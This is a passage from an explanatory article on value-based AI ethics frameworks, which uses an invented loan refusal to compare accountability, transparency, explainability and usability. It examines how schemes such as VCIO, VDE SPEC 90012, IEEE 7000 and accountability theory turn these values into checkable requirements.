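# Value-Based AI Ethics Frameworks: Accountability, Transparency, Explainability and Usability as Competing Criteria

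## What value-based AI ethics is, and what the four criteria mean

Value-based AI ethics is an approach to building and judging AI systems that starts from values, which are things people consider worth securing, such as privacy, fairness or accountability. Practitioners choose the values a system should serve, translate them into requirements that engineers can implement and inspectors can check, and judge the system by those requirements. A hiring tool that predicts job performance very well can still fail these requirements if rejected candidates have no way to contest its decisions.

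Accountability, transparency, explainability and usability are four values that people use as criteria in this way. They sound similar, and many official documents treat two of them as the same, so it helps to have an example that meets some of them but not others.

This case and its figures are invented. A woman applies to a bank for a loan of 10,000 euros. The bank's AI system, a statistical model trained on past loans, uses her income, debts and credit record to estimate a 14 percent chance that she will not repay. The bank rejects anyone whose estimate is above 10 percent, so it turns her down. Neither she nor the bank knows that her credit record includes an unpaid phone bill belonging to someone else with the same name. Without that bill, the estimate would have been 6 percent.

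### Values, principles, requirements and laws

A value describes what is good but not what people should do about it. Explainability is a value because, other things equal, it is better that people can learn why a system did what it did. A principle is a general statement of how to act on a value, such as "AI systems should be explainable". A requirement is specific enough for a system to fail it. For example, the bank might require every refusal letter to name the two entries in the applicant's file that raised the estimate most. An inspector could then check a hundred letters and count how many comply. Turning a principle into a requirement takes work, and there are methods for it, such as the VCIO model, which breaks a value down into questions with graded answers.

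A law differs from all of these because a state can enforce it against people who never agreed to it. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles applicants who are refused credit to the specific reasons, however the lender reached its decision.

Writers on AI ethics often blur these levels. *Implementing Ethics in AI* (Vakkuri, Kemell and Abrahamsson, 2019), for example, calls transparency and accountability "values" on one page and "principles" on the next. This is usually harmless, but it matters when an organisation announces a principle and its readers assume it is backed by a requirement.

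### Where the lists of principles came from

Designing for values is older than the current interest in AI. Batya Friedman, a researcher in human-computer interaction, and her colleagues developed Value Sensitive Design from the 1990s. Designers who use the method ask whom a technology will affect, which values are at stake for those people, and how technical choices support or undermine those values. They also consider people who never use the technology, such as the refused applicant, who is affected by a system the bank's staff use.

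Value Sensitive Design proceeds project by project, but in the late 2010s AI ethics also took the form of published lists of principles addressed to everyone. *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019) analysed 84 such documents from companies, institutes and national and international organisations. It found that they converged on core principles but diverged substantially on how to put them into practice. A review of 116 documents for the Council of Europe (2020) similarly found growing agreement on transparency, justice, non-maleficence (avoiding harm), responsibility and privacy. However, no principle appeared in all 116, and few of the documents came from the global south. A later review, *Worldwide AI Ethics* (2022), covered 200 documents. The agreement is real but fairly thin, because two organisations can both endorse transparency when one means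 publishing its code and the other means adding a line of small print.

Floridi and Cowls (2019), in *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society*, worried that so many lists of principles would create a "market for principles" in which organisations choose the ones they like. They sorted the 47 principles in six prominent lists under five headings. Four come from medical ethics: beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence, autonomy and justice. They added a fifth, explicability, which combines intelligibility ("how does it work?") and accountability ("who is responsible for the way it works?"). All six lists included some form of this principle, under names that ranged from "transparency" to "understandable and interpretable". Floridi and a larger group had proposed the same addition a year earlier in *AI4People*.

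Critics dispute whether explicability belongs beside the other four principles. Adams (2023) describes two objections in *Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence*. Some critics want to split it because they see control, transparency and accountability as separate goods that the single term obscures. Others want to drop it. They argue that a doctor who must avoid harm and respect a patient's choices already has to explain what an AI tool did, so explicability adds nothing to the older principles. Floridi and Cowls partly concede this when they describe explicability as enabling the other principles. Adams replies that a principle does not need to be at the highest level of generality if it connects abstract moral theory to the particular decisions people face, as explicability does for AI.

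The main question is whether explicability matters in itself, and the same doubt applies to all four criteria. The bank could document its model, explain the refusal, make the explanation easy to act on and answer to a regulator, and still have an unjust lending policy. But meeting the criteria does put somebody in a position to discover the injustice and object.

Two official documents of 2019 gave the principles their most influential form. An independent expert group wrote one of them, the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), and received more than 500 comments on its first draft. The guidelines set out seven requirements for trustworthy AI, including transparency and accountability. Transparency includes explainability, which means that people should get explanations of a system's decisions in a form that suits them. Accountability includes redress when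 things go wrong and auditability, which means that someone can assess the algorithms, data and design process. In July 2020 the group added a self-assessment checklist for developers and organisations that use AI.

The phrase "values-based principles" belongs to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, an intergovernmental body of 38 countries. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) contains five of them. Transparency and explainability share one, under which organisations should

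- give people a general understanding of the system,
- tell them when they are dealing with one,
- provide plain information about the data and factors behind an output, "where feasible and useful", and
- give those whom an output harms the information they need to challenge it.

Only the third item has that qualification, so a bank whose model is hard to explain has some leeway to withhold its reasons, but less to hide that it used a model.

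Accountability has its own principle in the OECD text. When ministers revised the text in May 2024, largely in response to generative AI, they moved traceability and risk management under that principle. Traceability means keeping a record of the data, processes and decisions behind a system. For the applicant, this would be the log showing which credit record the model read. Without it, nobody could find the stray phone bill. The OECD deliberately avoided the word "ethics" because, according to *Evolving with innovation*, its post about the 2024 update, ethics depends on values that vary between cultures. This objection is odd, since the OECD calls its own principles values-based.

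Both documents are still in use, but neither is legally binding. An OECD recommendation is a political commitment, and the OECD counts 47 adherents to this one, including the European Union. The expert group's guidelines now serve as background to the AI Act, the EU's binding regulation of 2024. In Recital 27, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, the legislators describe the group's seven points as "non-binding ethical principles", though the group itself had called them requirements. Floridi and Cowls's framework is a scholarly proposal with no official status, although Adams notes that the EU group adopted explicability from this line of work.

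Companies do not necessarily use the vocabulary of AI ethics guidelines. Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, searched 424 articles that OpenAI had published on its website up to July 2025 and found a form of the word "ethics" in 16. In 2024 alone, "safe" and "safety" appeared 687 times, compared with seven mentions of ethics. These counts suggest that the guidelines' vocabulary has had limited influence on one of the most prominent AI developers. They cannot show how the company behaves, and it could be doing much of what the guidelines recommend but calling it safety.

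### The four criteria together

This exact set of four criteria comes from *A Value-Based Approach to AI Ethics* (Iyer, Manshad and Brannon, 2025), a short article in a University of Guadalajara business journal. The article defines each criterion and illustrates it with an imagined system. The example for accountability is a hiring tool whose rejected candidates can contest the decision. For transparency, it is a crime-prediction system whose data and error rates are disclosed by the police department that uses it. For explainability, it is a diagnostic system that highlights the symptoms and image regions behind its conclusion. For usability, it is a personal finance assistant that adapts to how much its user knows about money.

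The article contains no data, and several of its references do not match the claims they accompany. For example, the sentence defining explainability cites a report on malicious uses of AI. A more interesting weakness is that the article illustrates each criterion with a different system, so it never examines how the four interact. Iyer and colleagues do not ask whether a hurried doctor could use all those highlights, confidence scores and alternative diagnoses, or whether opening the police model to outside researchers might expose personal records. They present the four criteria as supporting one another, and the only tension they mention is between the performance of complex models and two of the criteria, transparency and explainability. The article is a convenient statement of the criteria but offers no evidence that they are compatible.

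Putting all four into a single system shows how different they are.

Transparency is the availability of information about a system, its data, its makers and its use. The bank could publish its model's full documentation, including where the training data came from, which factors the model weighs and how often it is wrong. The applicant could read every page and still not know why the bank turned her down, because the documentation describes the model in general and the reason depends on the details in her file.

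Explainability is the capacity to give reasons for a system's output or behaviour that a given audience can understand. A bank that refuses an applicant credit could explain the decision by writing to her that an unpaid account on her credit record pushed her estimated risk over its limit, even if it had published nothing about the model. A table of numerical weights might explain the same refusal to the bank's analysts but mean nothing to her.

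Usability is how effectively, efficiently and satisfactorily particular people can reach their goals with a system or the information it gives. The letter falls short on usability because, although she understands it, it does not tell her which account is unpaid, who reported it or where to dispute it. With the creditor's name and a link to the credit bureau's correction form, she could start fixing the record the same evening. A system can also be usable without meeting the other three criteria. The bank's app might steer refused applicants smoothly to a smaller loan, and many might be content with that, without learning anything about the model or why they were refused.

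Accountability is a relation in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum that can question it, judge it and impose consequences. The forum may be a court, a regulator, a customer or a board. Suppose a financial ombudsman can demand the bank's file, find that the bank should have checked the entry, and order it to pay compensation. The bank is then accountable for the error even if it publishes nothing, its letters give no reasons and a complaint takes four months of paper forms. Conversely, a bank may publish its documentation, explain its refusals and supply the link, yet nobody has to answer for the delay when the correction arrives too late to help her.

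Accountability is not completely separate from transparency. Vakkuri and colleagues argue that accountability requires transparency, since nobody can assign responsibility without knowing why the system acted as it did and who made which decisions in building it. They are right that the ombudsman needs the file, but the bank only has to give it to the ombudsman, not publish it. A forum that had the file but no power to impose consequences would still not make the bank accountable.

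Usability is the criterion that lists of principles most often leave out. It is not among the eleven principles in *Artificial intelligence ethics guidelines for developers and users*, an overview of such guidelines, and neither the EU group nor the OECD gives it a heading. They do touch on it, since the EU group demands that systems be accessible regardless of disability and the OECD uses the phrase "plain and easy-to-understand". Usability is probably left out partly because it developed in a different profession. Xu (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, traces human-centred design to the personal computer boom of the 1980s, when engineers built machines mainly for experts and designers began to object on behalf of non-experts. Floridi and Cowls, by contrast, took their headings from medical ethics. Because of this omission, a bank could satisfy a typical list with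 a letter that its recipient cannot use.

The definitions leave two questions open. The first is whether one system can meet all four criteria at once, since a fuller explanation may be harder to use and a published model may be easier to game. The second is whether a list of principles can make anyone meet the criteria, which the philosopher Brent Mittelstadt doubted as early as 2019. Vakkuri and colleagues' interviews with eight people on three healthcare AI projects in Finland offer limited support for his doubt. One team, whose project formally required transparency, made sure it understood its algorithms in depth. The other two had no such requirement and used other companies' components without knowing how they worked, although developers on one of those teams acknowledged that transparency might matter.

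## How a value is turned into something that can be checked

An inspector can check explainability only through a requirement derived from it, such as the two entries in the bank's refusal letter. Several methods exist for deriving a requirement from a value, and all of them involve choices that the value itself does not determine. How meaningful a good grade is depends on those choices.

### Values, norms and design requirements

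In 2013 the Dutch philosopher of technology Ibo van de Poel used a three-level "values hierarchy" to describe how to translate values into design requirements. Values are at the top, norms are in the middle, and design requirements are at the bottom. Norms are rules about what to do or avoid for the sake of a value, and design requirements are specific enough for an engineer to build to. In one of his examples, housing for laying hens, the value is animal welfare, one norm is that hens should have enough living space, and the matching requirement is a minimum floor area for each hen.

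For the bank, the value might be explainability, and the norm might be that applicants should be able to learn why they were refused. The requirement would be the letter with its two entries.

Designers can read the hierarchy upwards or downwards. Reading upwards lets them test whether each item serves the one above it. Suppose the letter lists "an unpaid account" as its top entry. The letter meets the requirement but serves the norm badly, because the applicant cannot tell which account it means. The requirement therefore needs revising.

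Reading downwards is harder. Van de Poel calls this step specification, and it requires choices that can't be deduced from the value and that people could reasonably make differently. For example, the idea of explainability doesn't determine whether the letter should name two entries or five, or whether the bank owes the explanation to the applicant, to its own analysts or to both.

### The VCIO model

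A values hierarchy gives designers requirements but no scale for how well a system meets them. The VCIO model, from the AI Ethics Impact Group's *From Principles to Practice* (2020), adds one. The German engineering association VDE and the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a foundation, led the group, whose members included computer scientists and philosophers. The group complained that the many published guidelines left developers unsure how to implement them and gave watchdogs nothing definite to measure.

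VCIO stands for values, criteria, indicators and observables. A sub-criterion (called a "criterion" in the model) is a condition for fulfilling a value. An indicator is a question that tests whether the condition is met, and an observable is a graded answer to that question.

In the 2022 version of the model, for example, one sub-criterion of transparency is intelligibility. One of its indicators is whether the explanations of a system's outcomes adequately inform the people affected. A system gets an A on this indicator if its developers based the explanations on feedback from those people, for instance by testing drafts on them. It gets a C if nobody consulted them, and a G, the lowest grade, if the explanations are not adapted to them. A bank whose lawyers wrote a careful refusal letter without testing it on applicants would get a C.

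That grade depends on how the bank produced the letter and only indirectly on whether applicants understand it. User testing is neither necessary nor sufficient for a clear letter. The indicator uses it as a proxy, presumably because an assessor can check test records more easily than comprehension.

The AI Ethics Impact Group acknowledged such choices, writing that nobody can deduce the lower levels from the higher ones because "the normative load runs through all four levels" and people must deliberate again at each. So a transparency grade reflects both what was measured and what a committee thought transparency should mean.

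The group wanted to print the results on a label like the energy label on a refrigerator, with a letter rating for each of six values. The label would describe a system without showing whether it is acceptable. The group proposed judging acceptability with a separate risk matrix, which sorts uses of AI by how much harm they could do and how far the affected people depend on the decision. The matrix runs from class 0, which needs no ethical assessment, to class 4, where no algorithmic system should make the decision.

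### How VDE SPEC 90012 grades a system

In April 2022, VDE turned the model into a detailed grading scheme with Hauschke and Hildebrandt's *VCIO based description of systems for AI trustworthiness characterisation*, better known as VDE SPEC 90012. It covers five values (transparency, accountability, privacy, fairness and reliability), with 15 sub-criteria and 53 indicators under them.

An assessor picks one observable for each indicator, which gives the indicator a grade from A to G. The grades are converted to scores from 0 for A to 6 for G, so lower scores are better. The assessor averages the indicator scores under each sub-criterion, rounds the result and converts it back to a letter. The assessor then combines the sub-criterion grades in the same way, weighted equally, into a grade for the value.

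Anchor indicators can override the average. A negative anchor is a necessary condition, so a G on it gives the sub-criterion a G. A positive anchor is a sufficient condition, so an A on it gives the sub-criterion an A, regardless of the other answers. Assessors may skip some indicators that do not apply to the system.

In the specification's tables, however, only one of the 53 indicators is labelled an anchor. This positive anchor, on anonymity, gives the sub-criterion on protecting personal data an A if the developers can justify the claim that their dataset contains no personal data. None of the twelve transparency indicators is an anchor, and neither is compliance with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. A company that broke the GDPR but earned an A on the other two privacy sub-criteria would average (6+0+0)/3 = 2, which is a C for privacy.

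In this scheme, transparency and accountability are values, while explainability falls under transparency as the intelligibility sub-criterion (T3). The four indicators for T3 are whether the developers chose the most intelligible model that would do the job (T3.1), how explainable the system is (T3.2), whether its interface informs users (T3.3) and whether its explanations inform affected people (T3.4).

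Usability has no heading of its own. Its parts are split among transparency, accountability and privacy, so a system could be hard to use in all three respects without any grade showing it. Whether the interface informs its users counts towards transparency, while the effort it takes to understand and operate the system (A3.2) counts towards accountability, as part of human oversight. Assessors can skip A3.2 unless a human makes the final decision, so they can leave it out if the bank refuses applicants automatically. It would not have helped the applicant much anyway, since it concerns the "intended user", here a member of the bank's staff. She most needs an easy way to correct the stray phone bill, and the closest indicator to that (P3.3, on whether affected people can review and rectify their data) belongs to privacy.

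The committee's choices also show in an accountability sub-criterion titled "corporate/institutional liability". Its two indicators cover whether a feedback channel exists and how easily people can reach it, but not who pays when the system causes harm.

If every level needs new normative decisions, it matters who makes them. The experts Hauschke and Hildebrandt list came from companies such as Bosch, BASF, Siemens and SAP, the testing company TÜV Süd, and universities and research institutes. The list includes no consumer organisation, and VDE published no draft beforehand, so refused applicants, or people who could speak for them, had no obvious way to object to the indicators.

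### What the averages hide

The following grades are invented. The bank documents its data and its model thoroughly and gives outsiders the highest level of access that earns credit under the scheme. But it never compared its model with simpler ones, nobody knows how to interpret the model, and neither staff nor applicants get explanations suited to them. All four intelligibility indicators therefore get a G.

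| Sub-criterion of transparency | Grade | Score |
|---|---|---|
| T1 Documentation of datasets | A | 0 |
| T2 Documentation of the system's operation | A | 0 |
| T3 Intelligibility | G | 6 |
| T4 Access for people outside the authorities | A | 0 |

The average is (0+0+6+0)/4 = 1.5, which rounds to 2, so a system that nobody can interpret gets a C for transparency, the third-best of seven grades.

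The bank's model might even get a B for transparency. Suppose the bank compares it with simpler models, publishes the comparison and keeps the opaque model anyway. That earns a B on T3.1, so intelligibility averages (1+6+6+6)/4 = 4.75, which rounds to 5, an F. Transparency then averages 5/4 = 1.25, which is a B (1) under ordinary rounding but a C (2) if assessors always round up. Hauschke and Hildebrandt tell assessors to round "to the next integer", and their only example, which turns 0.5 into 1, fits both readings.

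Weighting sub-criteria equally also gives their indicators unequal weight when one sub-criterion has more indicators than another. Documentation of datasets has two indicators and intelligibility has four, so, leaving rounding aside, each dataset indicator makes up an eighth of the transparency grade and each intelligibility indicator a sixteenth. Whether the bank recorded where its data came from therefore counts twice as much as whether anyone can explain the model's decisions. Probably no one intended this, since it results from how many questions the committee happened to write under each heading.

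*Quantitative AI Risk Assessments* (2022) compares summary scores to a course grade that combines a term's tests and assignments. It warns that, at worst, the summary hides critical information.

VDE SPEC 90012 can reasonably be defended on the grounds that a C describes a system without approving it, since the specification sets no minimum requirements and leaves companies, users and governments to set their own. The full results also include the G, but most people would see only the label, which has one letter per value. A procurement office that required at least a C for transparency would therefore accept this system without learning that it is uninterpretable.

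Making one of the intelligibility indicators a negative anchor would not change the bank's C in this example. The rules allow anchors only for sub-criteria, not for values, and the sub-criterion already has a G. To change the result, a low grade on a sub-criterion would have to limit the grade of the value itself, for instance through a rule that no value can score better than a D if one of its sub-criteria has a G.

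Some newer schemes account for the worst result. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which companies can use to classify AI agents they build for themselves, has assessors score up to twelve risk dimensions from 1 (low) to 3 (high). They average the scores but also store the highest one and use it in setting the final risk tier. An agent with eleven 1s and one 3 would average 1.17, but its stored score would be 3.

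*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) offers a choice between mean and worst-case scoring. The worst-case option takes a model's lowest score on each test item, then averages those scores across a cluster of items, so good results on the other items can still mask a terrible result on one.

VDE SPEC 90012 makes an exception to averaging when a system contains several datasets or models, and gives an indicator the lowest grade among them. This is presumably because good documentation of one dataset cannot make up for missing documentation of another. The same objection seems to apply when averaging lets good documentation make up for missing explanations.

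To meet a minimum grade, though, the bank might have to replace its model with a less accurate one. An app that brightens holiday photos could fail the same minimum, although hardly anyone needs its decisions explained. So the minimum has to depend on what the system is used for, and somebody has to set it for each use.

### Adding principles: the VPCIO model

In *Implementing AI ethics* (2025), Martin, Schmidt and Hillerbrand extend VCIO to VPCIO by inserting principles between values and criteria. Their main reason is that principles guide action and values do not. They also point out that most AI ethics guidelines consist of principles, many of them shared across guidelines, so a model without principles is hard to connect to that literature.

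VPCIO has only three values: well-being, justice and understanding. Accountability becomes a principle under justice, and transparency becomes a principle under both justice and understanding. In VDE SPEC 90012, explainability is part of transparency, but Martin and colleagues treat explicability as the broader principle, which includes both transparency and intelligibility.

This affects the bank's grade. If assessors kept VDE's averages, and intelligibility got a G while everything else got an A, explicability would average intelligibility's G and transparency's A to get (0+6)/2 = 3, a D. The same system with the same answers gets a C for transparency under one arrangement and a D for explicability under the other, because intelligibility is one of four parts in the first and one of two in the second. Both arrangements are defensible, so neither grade can be the true one.

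Martin and colleagues also change the anchors so that a negative anchor can fail at a grade better than G and the failure can carry all the way up to the value. They illustrate this with fictional ratings for a robot that searches for radiological hazards. Its protection against attacks gets a D because its developers have only partly defined the security measures. The robot still gets a B for well-being if that failure stays at the level of the sub-criterion, but a D if it carries up to the value.

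Whether a low grade on one part of a value should lower the grade for the whole value depends on how the system is used. Martin and colleagues show this with two more invented cases. A face-swapping app produces worse pictures when one face is light-skinned and the other dark. A robot has a 50 percent chance of detecting a person of colour in a danger zone, but a 95 percent chance of detecting anyone else. They argue that the robot's failure should count against the entire value of justice, since lives may depend on detection. For the app, they think it could be enough to show the low grade openly and average it with the others.

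This is an improvement, because a minimum that carries upwards would stop the bank's documentation from compensating for its opaque model. But someone must still decide for each use which indicators are anchors, at what grade they fail and how far the failure spreads. Martin and colleagues assume that another body will do this. Two such bodies could give the same system very different grades, which weakens the comparability that made a label attractive.

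### Starting from the people affected: IEEE 7000

Both models give assessors a ready-made list of values. IEEE 7000, a 2021 standard from the engineering association IEEE, instead gives an organisation a process for finding its own. The project team first describes how and where people will use the system and whom it will affect. The team then works with those stakeholders to identify the values at stake, asking what benefits and harms the system could bring, how it might affect people's character, and which duties it involves. These questions come from utilitarian, virtue and duty ethics respectively.

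The team ranks the values and derives "ethical value requirements" from them. It then turns these into technical or organisational requirements, based on how serious the risk to each value is. It records its reasoning so that others can trace a feature back to the value behind it.

The bank might learn from talking to refused applicants that many discover errors in their records only after a refusal. An ethical value requirement could be that applicants can dispute an entry before a refusal becomes final. The system requirement might be that the bank's app shows the name of each creditor and holds the application open for 14 days. The bank would not have arrived at that feature from any indicator in VDE SPEC 90012, though the one on rectifying data comes close.

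The weakness is that the organisation runs the process itself. The AI Ethics Impact Group warned in 2020 that a pure process approach may invite "fig leaf behaviour", especially from large companies with well-staffed compliance departments, and that it tends to leave sensitive decisions to internal committees. A bank could follow every step of IEEE 7000, rank applicants' interests low and document the ranking. The standard contains no grade that would expose this, and two systems built under it may have no requirements in common.

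### Showing the conflicts: a circle of values

Lists and hierarchies also make it easy to overlook that serving one value may hurt another. *Towards a multi-stakeholder value-based assessment framework for algorithmic systems* (Yurrita, Murray-Rust and colleagues, 2022) arranges values in a circle to show these conflicts. The idea comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who arranged basic human values in the same way. Neighbouring values share a motive, and values on opposite sides tend to conflict.

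On one axis, privacy, security and performance, grouped as "conservation", lie opposite transparency and explainability, grouped as "openness". On the other, respect for the public interest, fairness and non-discrimination lie opposite contestability, human control and human agency. In the running example, a team designing a system to approve life insurance could see at once that a fuller explanation may threaten the confidentiality of medical data.

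Each value then breaks down into sub-criteria and "manifestations", which can be numbers (such as error rates), practices (such as giving access to data) or documents (such as a written declaration of consent). The eleven values in Yurrita and colleagues' appendix do not include accountability or usability, although the appendix lists information on who is accountable as a manifestation of contestability.

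Yurrita and colleagues contrast their framework, which is meant to start a discussion among stakeholders, with the "deterministic" approach of the AI Ethics Impact Group. That description is only partly fair, because the group insisted that people must negotiate every level of VCIO. But once a committee has fixed the tables and the averages, the answers determine the grade without further discussion. Yurrita and colleagues' circle keeps the discussion open, but it produces no result that a buyer or regulator could compare.

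A fixed circle can also mislead about particular cases. It places privacy opposite explainability, but the framework's sub-criteria for privacy include people's rights to see and correct their data. For the refused applicant, these rights and a good explanation work together, since both would lead her to the phone bill. Privacy and explainability would conflict if the bank explained her refusal by comparing her with other customers whose details she could then guess.

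### Evidence of use

VCIO has had the most visible influence on later standards. In November 2024 the IEEE Standards Association (2024) announced a joint specification that combines VDE SPEC 90012 with two other schemes and grades systems on six principles. The association contrasted this approach with traditional pass/fail assessments. The specification then went to an IEEE working group that is writing a formal standard, P8000.1. According to IEEE, the group approved its first draft on 22 April 2026.

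The German government's MISSION KI initiative also used the joint specification, but its own standard gives a pass-or-fail result. VDE's *Verifiable AI quality* (2025) announced the standard's launch on 26 November 2025, together with a digital testing portal. The standard is voluntary and covers only systems below the "high-risk" threshold of the EU's AI Act. It would not cover the bank's loan model, because the Act treats scoring people's creditworthiness as high-risk.

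*MISSION KI*, the standard's entry in the OECD's catalogue of AI tools, explains how the standard works. An organisation describes its use case and determines how much protection each requirement needs. For a system that distributes electricity, for example, non-discrimination matters little, but transparency matters a great deal because operators and regulators must be able to check the system's decisions. The organisation then uses a VCIO catalogue to grade the system from A to D, with an A required where the protection need is high, and backs the grades with evidence.

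This supplies the minimum grade that VDE SPEC 90012 lacks, and the minimum varies with the use. In one passage of the OECD entry, the minimum applies to each sub-criterion. Explainability and interpretability form their own sub-criterion, so an uninterpretable system with a high protection need would fail. But in another passage the minimum applies to each value, so good documentation might again compensate for missing explanations, depending on how assessors combine the grades.

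The headings have changed over time. Accountability is a value in VDE SPEC 90012. It is not among the joint specification's six principles or MISSION KI's six dimensions, but it reappears as one of seven separate scores in P8000.1. Usability is not a heading in any of the four.

There is much less evidence that organisations use these schemes. The OECD's catalogue lists no use cases for the MISSION KI standard. VDE has offered to guide companies through assessments since at least February 2026 (*Quality Evaluation of Low-Risk AI Systems*, VDE, 2026), but does not say how many customers it has had. VDE also helped write the standard and documents the results jointly with the company being assessed, so a favourable report from this service is not independent.

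At least one certification scheme in use, IEEE CertifAIEd, derives its criteria from IEEE 7000. TÜV SÜD used the scheme to certify the company Digicust after an assessment of about a year that ended in summer 2024, according to Euro Security's *TÜV SÜD issues certificate for ethically responsible Artificial Intelligence applications to Digicust*. By November 2024, the IEEE Standards Association had authorised 167 assessors in 28 countries. None of these sources reports whether people affected by a certified system fare any better.

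## Accountability: who must answer, to whom, and with what consequence

Accountability concerns whether an organisation must answer for its decisions, such as a bank's refusal of an applicant. The bank can hold a certificate for its AI system and still owe the applicant no answer. People also use the word for almost anything they admire in an organisation. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) cites a review of 217 articles about non-governmental organisations that found 113 different conceptions of accountability.

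### Accountability as a relation

A much narrower definition, which treats accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum, has become influential in research on AI. Mark Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration, set it out in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) as a way to establish whether EU institutions really answer to anyone. The table applies each element of the definition to the refused loan, using invented details.

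| Element | In the loan case | What fails without it |
|---|---|---|
| An actor | The bank answers for the refusal | The bank blames its software supplier, the supplier blames the credit bureau, and the complaint has no addressee |
| A forum | The applicant takes her case to the financial ombudsman | The bank explains its lending policy on its website, to nobody in particular |
| A duty to explain and justify | The bank must hand over the file and defend its use of the unpaid phone bill | The bank answers only when that suits it |
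| Questions | The ombudsman asks how the bank checks that an entry belongs to the right person | The bank selects the facts, and nobody learns that it has no such check |
| Judgement | The ombudsman finds that the bank should have checked | Two versions of events remain and nobody decides between them |
| Consequences | The bank must compensate the applicant and reconsider the loan | The bank apologises and still checks nothing |

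For Bovens, the possibility of consequences separates being held to account from merely supplying information. These consequences don't have to be formal penalties. Many ombudsmen cannot impose penalties, yet they often secure redress. Sometimes another body applies the pressure, as when parliament acts on an audit office's report of waste.

The kind of consequence matters too. Cranefield and Oren list four remedies: correcting the failure, punishing those responsible, paying compensation and guaranteeing that the failure will not happen again. If the bank only pays compensation, it could still make the same mistake with the next person who shares a name with a debtor.

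The political scientist Lindberg objects that talk of actors and forums renames old ideas and blurs the line between accountability and other limits on power. Under Lindberg's own definition of accountability, whoever hands over the power to decide may demand a justification from whoever receives it. A bank's board is accountable to shareholders in this sense, but not to the refused applicant, who handed nothing over. Bovens's definition covers her case because a forum, such as a court, need not have delegated any power. That makes it more useful for AI, where the people a system harms have often had no part in choosing it. But it also causes some of the blurring Lindberg objects to, since even a journalist can count as a forum.

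Most organisations answer to several forums with different demands, which Bovens calls the problem of many eyes. A bank's supervisor may ask whether its estimates are accurate across all its loans, while shareholders ask whether losses are falling. The bank could satisfy both without having to answer to anyone responsible for asking about a phone bill.

### Responsibility, liability and blame

Suppose a clerk at the credit bureau put the phone bill in the wrong file, and the bank's head of lending had the job of checking the data the bank buys. Both are responsible, but in different senses. The clerk caused the failure, and the head of lending had a duty to check the data.

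Neither kind of responsibility guarantees accountability. Cranefield and Oren repeat an example about a bus passenger who leaves a seat empty. As a result, the two strangers on either side of it meet and later marry. The passenger is partly responsible for the marriage, but nobody can demand a justification.

Liability is a legal duty to compensate. In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) distinguish people who step forward to answer from those who step forward to pay. Under strict liability, a party must pay even if nobody proves it did wrong. The bank could therefore owe the applicant money without having to explain its conduct. It could also explain everything to a regulator and still owe her nothing.

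Blame requires both causing a harm and being at fault. If the clerk followed the bureau's procedure exactly, the clerk caused the error but may deserve no blame, and the people who wrote the procedure may deserve more. An organisation that confuses these ideas can dismiss the clerk or pay compensation and claim to have been accountable without explaining why the bank relied on an unchecked record.

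### Four barriers

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum identified four barriers to holding anyone accountable for harm involving computers. Cooper and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, later restated these barriers for machine learning.

The first is "many hands", meaning that so many people contribute to a computer system that it is hard to tell whose action caused the harm. Machine learning involves even more people, because one team may define the task, another collect the data and a third tune a model that a different company trained for general use. Cooper and colleagues regard tracing the harm as difficult but possible. A forum can also avoid much of the difficulty by holding the whole organisation to account, which Bovens describes as a common strategy of courts and regulators. The bank then has to work out which department failed.

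The second barrier is "bugs", the habit of treating software errors as natural hazards. This excuse is more plausible in machine learning, since even a good model makes some mistakes. If a tumour detector is 94 percent accurate, its developers can describe every missed tumour as an expected error. But somebody chose to use the detector knowing its error rate, and that person can be asked what safeguards they arranged for its errors.

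The third barrier to accountability is blaming the computer, which Nissenbaum compared to blaming the bullet in a shooting. A newer version blames the mathematics. When investigators reported bias in Northpointe's risk-assessment tool, the company replied that different mathematical definitions of fairness are incompatible, and pointed to one under which its tool showed no bias. Cooper and colleagues object that this treats a choice made by people as a property of the system.

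The fourth barrier is ownership without liability. Companies claim strong property rights over software while disclaiming liability for it in their terms of service, and some cite trade secrecy to refuse access to independent auditors. Cooper and colleagues favour strict liability for many harms that involve many hands, so that the cost falls on those best placed to prevent them. They argue from examples and do not measure how often each barrier defeats a complaint.

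### Why publishing the code is not enough

Since secrecy strengthens several of these barriers, an obvious remedy is to make organisations publish their source code, the instructions that programmers write. *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), a law review article by Kroll, Huey and other computer scientists and lawyers, contains the best-known argument against relying on this.

Kroll and colleagues argue that publishing a system's code is often not enough for accountability. Most people cannot read code, and even experts struggle to predict from it what a program will do. With machine learning, the code may show only how the system learned, because the rule it applies comes from the data. Outsiders also cannot tell whether the published rule is the one the organisation used. Data & Society's *Transparency ≠ Accountability* gives the example of Heartbleed, a security flaw that entered the widely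 used program OpenSSL in 2011. The code was public and many experts worked with it, but nobody identified the flaw until 2014.

Publication is often not necessary either, because an organisation can prove some facts about a decision process while keeping the process secret. For the bank, the method would work roughly like this:

1. Before taking applications, the bank publishes a cryptographic commitment to its model. This is a short piece of data that works like a sealed envelope: it reveals nothing about the model, but the bank cannot swap the model later without detection.
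2. For each applicant, the bank makes similar commitments to the data it used and the decision it reached.
3. It then publishes a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that the committed model, applied to the committed data, produces the committed decision. The proof reveals none of the three.
4. If a dispute reaches court, the bank hands over the model and a digital key, and the court checks that they match the original commitment.

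This establishes what Kroll and colleagues call procedural regularity, meaning that the bank fixed its rules before it knew who would apply and used the same rules for everyone, so the applicant would know that nobody had singled her out.

The proof would not have helped her with the phone bill, because it would correctly show that the bank had applied its usual model to the data it held, and those data were wrong. Kroll and colleagues say that procedural regularity cannot show that a rule is good policy. They add that an organisation can publish a commitment and later refuse to open it, in which case an authority may have to punish it and assume the worst. The method therefore gives better evidence to a forum that somebody still has to create.

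### The working parts

Most organisations rely on simpler instruments, and each of them can turn into paperwork that changes nothing.

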